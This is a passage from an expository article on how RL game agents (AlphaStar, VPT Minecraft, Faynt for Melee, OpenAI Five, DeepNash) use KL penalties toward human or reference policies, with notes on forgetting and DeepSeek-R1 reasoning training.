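The agents with the penalty did better against Medium bots, and the agent without it did better against Hard ones. The first result could reflect practice, because the penalised agents had trained against a mix of Easy and Medium bots, while the other had faced only an Easy Zerg bot. The agents also discounted future rewards differently. A reward loses half its value after 138 steps at the unpenalised agent's setting of 0.995 per step, compared with 693 steps at the others' setting of 0.999. The lower setting alone favours a quick attack. Opanowicz found the unpenalised run the least stable,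 but the study can't establish that the missing penalty caused either the instability or the rush.

### Learning without playing

*AlphaStar Unplugged* describes agents that depended on human games even more than AlphaStar did. They learned from about 1.4 million recorded games, more than 30 years of play, and could play new games only for evaluation, not for training.

When an agent learns only from recorded games, large departures from human play are risky even without an explicit penalty. The agent may overestimate an action that people never took in some situation, and it cannot try the action to check. There are so many possible actions at each step that the recordings leave out almost all of them. Several methods that estimate the value of a new policy as it changes sometimes failed to win a single game against the weakest test opponent, and none of them beat plain imitation.

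The successful agents improved on human play in a single step. The researchers trained one network to predict players' actions and another to predict who would win if people continued the game. They then used the second network to favour the better human actions, during either training or play. Its estimates apply to human play, so they become less reliable as the agent moves away from it. AlphaZero, by contrast, could repeat its improvement step indefinitely because it played new games with each new policy. Even so, the best agents in the study won 90% of their games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation policy, which suggests that the recorded games contained better play than imitation alone had captured.

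### Minecraft and the problem of forgetting

OpenAI ran one of the clearest tests of a KL penalty in a different kind of game, Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent to play it with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. People have posted huge numbers of Minecraft videos online, but these don't record which keys the players pressed. The team therefore paid people to play while it recorded their inputs, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer a player's inputs from video. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can use what happened after an action as well as before it. It identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labeled play.

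Reinforcement learning from random weights had almost no chance in this game. Gathering one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the agent already faces a tree. An agent that attacks at random half the time would succeed about once in 10^18 attempts. The imitating policy gathered logs regularly and sometimes made a crafting table, averaging 0.19 tables per hour of play compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

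For reinforcement learning, OpenAI started from the policy that imitated human players and replaced the usual entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward that policy. As in StarCraft, human play is a far better guide to exploration than random actions. With the penalty, the agent learned to make diamond tools, which can take a proficient player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Without the penalty, an agent that started from the same policy learned to collect logs and make planks, sticks and crafting tables, but went no further.

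The likely reason is that early training destroyed skills the agent would need later. A policy trained on human play that includes smelting iron may have some ability to do it, but that ability brings no reward until the agent has iron ore and a furnace. Meanwhile, thousands of updates for chopping wood change the same network, so the agent may lose the ability to smelt before it reaches the furnace.

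Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues studied this effect more generally in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). They found that a pretrained policy gets worse, often catastrophically, in situations it doesn't visit early in fine-tuning, even if it handled them well before. Standard methods for retaining old skills reduced the damage. In NetHack, a dungeon game whose later levels look very different from early ones, these methods raised the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000.

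The pretrained NetHack policy had imitated a scripted program, not people, so the gain came from preserving existing skills, regardless of their source. At least for playing strength, the human origin of AlphaStar's reference policy may likewise have mattered less than the policy's competence in many situations.

Forgetting could also explain AlphaStar's ablation, in which reinforcement learning gained little until DeepMind added the penalty. This overlaps with DeepMind's own explanation, that training abandons strategies that are harder to improve, but the remedies differ. If the agent has mainly stopped trying some strategies, a penalty in its own games should bring them back. But if it has forgotten how to carry them out, training on stored examples of the relevant situations should work better. Opanowicz's third agent did train on such examples, but the runs also differed in other ways,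 so the result can't show which explanation is right.

### Faynt and a looser penalty

In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) used the penalty without stating an aim of making their agents play like people. They trained the agents for Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game in which two players try to knock each other off a platform. They used about 840,000 human replays to train two policies, with 10 million and 75 million parameters, which could both play all 26 characters. In later supervised training, they increasingly favoured games won by highly ranked players. They then trained the smaller network on the larger one's probabilities as well as on human inputs.

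Human data therefore supplied a starting policy and a fixed reference for the KL penalty. Faynt had no human plans to follow and did no search. Written with h for the supervised policy and π for the learning policy, its training loss was

L = w · P + β · KL(π_old‖π) + λ₁ · KL(π‖h) + λ₂ · KL(h‖π),

where P is the policy loss for earning rewards and π_old is the version that had just played the training games. The β term limits how much the policy changes in one update. The λ₁ and λ₂ terms are the reverse and forward KL penalties toward human play.

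The smaller agent went through two runs with very different settings.

| Setting or result | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the policy loss, w | 1 | 3 |
| Weight on KL(π‖h), λ₁ | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Weight on KL(h‖π), λ₂ | 0 | 0.003 |
| Weight on change per update, β | 0 | 0.3 |
| Time for a future reward to lose half its value | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Training opponents | Itself and the built-in computer player | Itself |
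| KL(π‖h) per decision at the selected version | 0.004 nats | 0.14 nats |

In the first run, the policy stayed very close to the supervised policy, and its results soon levelled off. Training for nearly twice as long raised the divergence only from 0.0043 to 0.0047 nats and didn't clearly change the policy's strength. The selected version lost all 34 games against the Grandmaster version of Slippi-AI, an earlier project that also combined human replays with self-play.

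In the second run, λ₁ was about 33 times smaller and the weight on the policy loss tripled, so the penalty for departing from human play fell about a hundredfold relative to the reward for playing well. Within about eleven hours, the agent cut the damage it took from a test opponent by more than two-thirds. The selected version then won 240 of 244 games against 14 versions of Slippi-AI, with both sides playing the same character from the opponent's roster.

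The weaker penalty may not explain all of this, because the team changed several settings at once. It also ran a more controlled comparison, in which three agents continued from the same point with λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 0.03, 0.01 or 0.003. All three improved greatly and won all 50 of their games against two of the Slippi-AI versions. Against two others, including the Grandmaster version, agents with a lower weight scored better in every set of games, but the differences between 0.01 and 0.003 were within the range of chance. The exact weight therefore mattered little among these three settings. But even the highest of them penalized departures from human play about ten times less than the first run did, relative to the policy loss. The original penalty may well have been the main obstacle, which the team could have tested by continuing training with every new setting except the lower λ₁.

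### How far Faynt moved from human play

Faynt makes 60 decisions per second, so an average divergence of 0.14 nats per decision adds up to about 8.4 nats per second. An observer who knew both policies would typically need one second of play to reach odds of more than 4,000 to one that the trained agent was playing. For the version from the first run, reaching those odds would take about half a minute. These figures are approximate because the supervised policy read the learning agent's stored memory of the game instead of forming its own.

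The divergence in the other direction, KL(h‖π), reached 0.30 nats. It is larger than the first figure, as one would expect if the agent had mainly dropped actions people use rather than added many new ones. The policy's entropy also fell from 0.74 to 0.33 nats, equivalent to going from about 2.1 equally likely options per decision to 1.4. A small λ₂ evidently did not preserve the full variety of human inputs. Part of this narrowing could be the agent choosing its most probable human actions more consistently. Janati and colleagues report prediction scores on human replays only for the supervised policies, so the scores don't show whether the agent's most probable actions also changed.

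Faynt's handling of the game is less human because the team wanted the strongest possible agent and chose not to add a reaction delay, which would have made it less responsive. Its opponents in the 244 games waited 21 or 24 frames, or about 350 to 400 milliseconds, before carrying out an action. That must have helped Faynt, though the team did not measure how much. In a separate test against a version of Slippi-AI without the delay, the small agent won 23 of 68 games before reinforcement learning and all 68 afterward, so most of its improvement can't have come from faster reactions. Janati and colleagues selected their agents for strength alone, whereas Jacob and colleagues had found settings in chess and Go that improved both strength and the prediction of human moves.

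Faynt also bears on the forgetting explanation. Its reinforcement learning used only Fox-against-Fox games, but the skills it learned seem to have carried over to the other 25 characters, which relied on the same weights. The supervised policy had lost 8 of 12 games with six characters to a version of Slippi-AI. After reinforcement learning, the agent won all 24 games against that version with 12 different characters, though the test conditions differed somewhat. The penalty may have protected the agent's other skills, but it applied only in Fox games, and there is no run without it for comparison.

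### Hidden information without human games

Two strong systems show that neither hidden information nor real-time play is enough to make human data necessary, although StarCraft, Minecraft and Melee might suggest that complex games require it.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map and can see enemies only within their own side's vision. It started from random weights and learned through self-play, with no human replays. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in a version of the game with a reduced choice of characters. Han and colleagues put the training hardware at 1,536 graphics processors and 172,800 processor cores, more than three times as many cores as AlphaStar used.

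Dota 2 is also easier to explore than StarCraft in that each player controls a single unit, which may have up to 80,000 possible actions (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, *AI and Wargaming*, 2020). A StarCraft player may command hundreds of units, with far more possible orders. OpenAI also used human knowledge in other forms. Its engineers rewarded the agent for intermediate achievements, such as earning gold and destroying towers, and wrote scripts that decided which items to buy. The rewards gave the agent feedback on its progress long before a game ended, and the scripts meant it did not have to discover some long-term plans itself. OpenAI Five therefore shows that human games are unnecessary in such a setting, but it leaves open whether a program can succeed without human guidance.

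DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, is a closer parallel to AlphaZero because it learned entirely from self-play. It plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Players have to bluff and sometimes act unpredictably, because an opponent can exploit any regular habit. DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on an online platform and reached the platform's all-time top three.

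Even without human data, DeepNash kept a form of the KL penalty. During training, each player's reward for an action fell by

η · log(π(a) / p(a)),

where p is a reference policy and η sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent received the same amount, so that one side's loss remained the other's gain. Averaged over the player's own actions, this amount is η times KL(π‖p). Training continued until the policy had settled near the best one under this penalty. That policy then became the new reference, and the process began again.

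The penalty damps the cycling that ordinary self-play is prone to, so the players can settle on a mixture of strategies. Repeatedly replacing the reference policy then lets them approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, instead of staying tied to the one they started with.

A KL penalty can therefore stabilize self-play without making it resemble human play. TStarBot-X's second penalty, whose reference was taken from 12 hours earlier, worked on a similar principle. A moving reference can't supply knowledge the program has never had. Random players in Stratego can still capture pieces and occasionally win, which gives self-play something to learn from, but random play in Minecraft almost never produces a log of wood.

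Developers training language models to reason have since faced the same choice between human examples and pure trial and error. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to solve mathematics and programming problems through reinforcement learning without first being trained on worked examples of reasoning. Its underlying model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, whereas AlphaZero started without any human games. Training rewarded correct answers and a basic format, and the share of problems the model solved on a demanding American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its written reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, since neither fault made an answer wrong. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with thousands of curated examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one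 language. That reward slightly lowered the model's scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the results easier to read.
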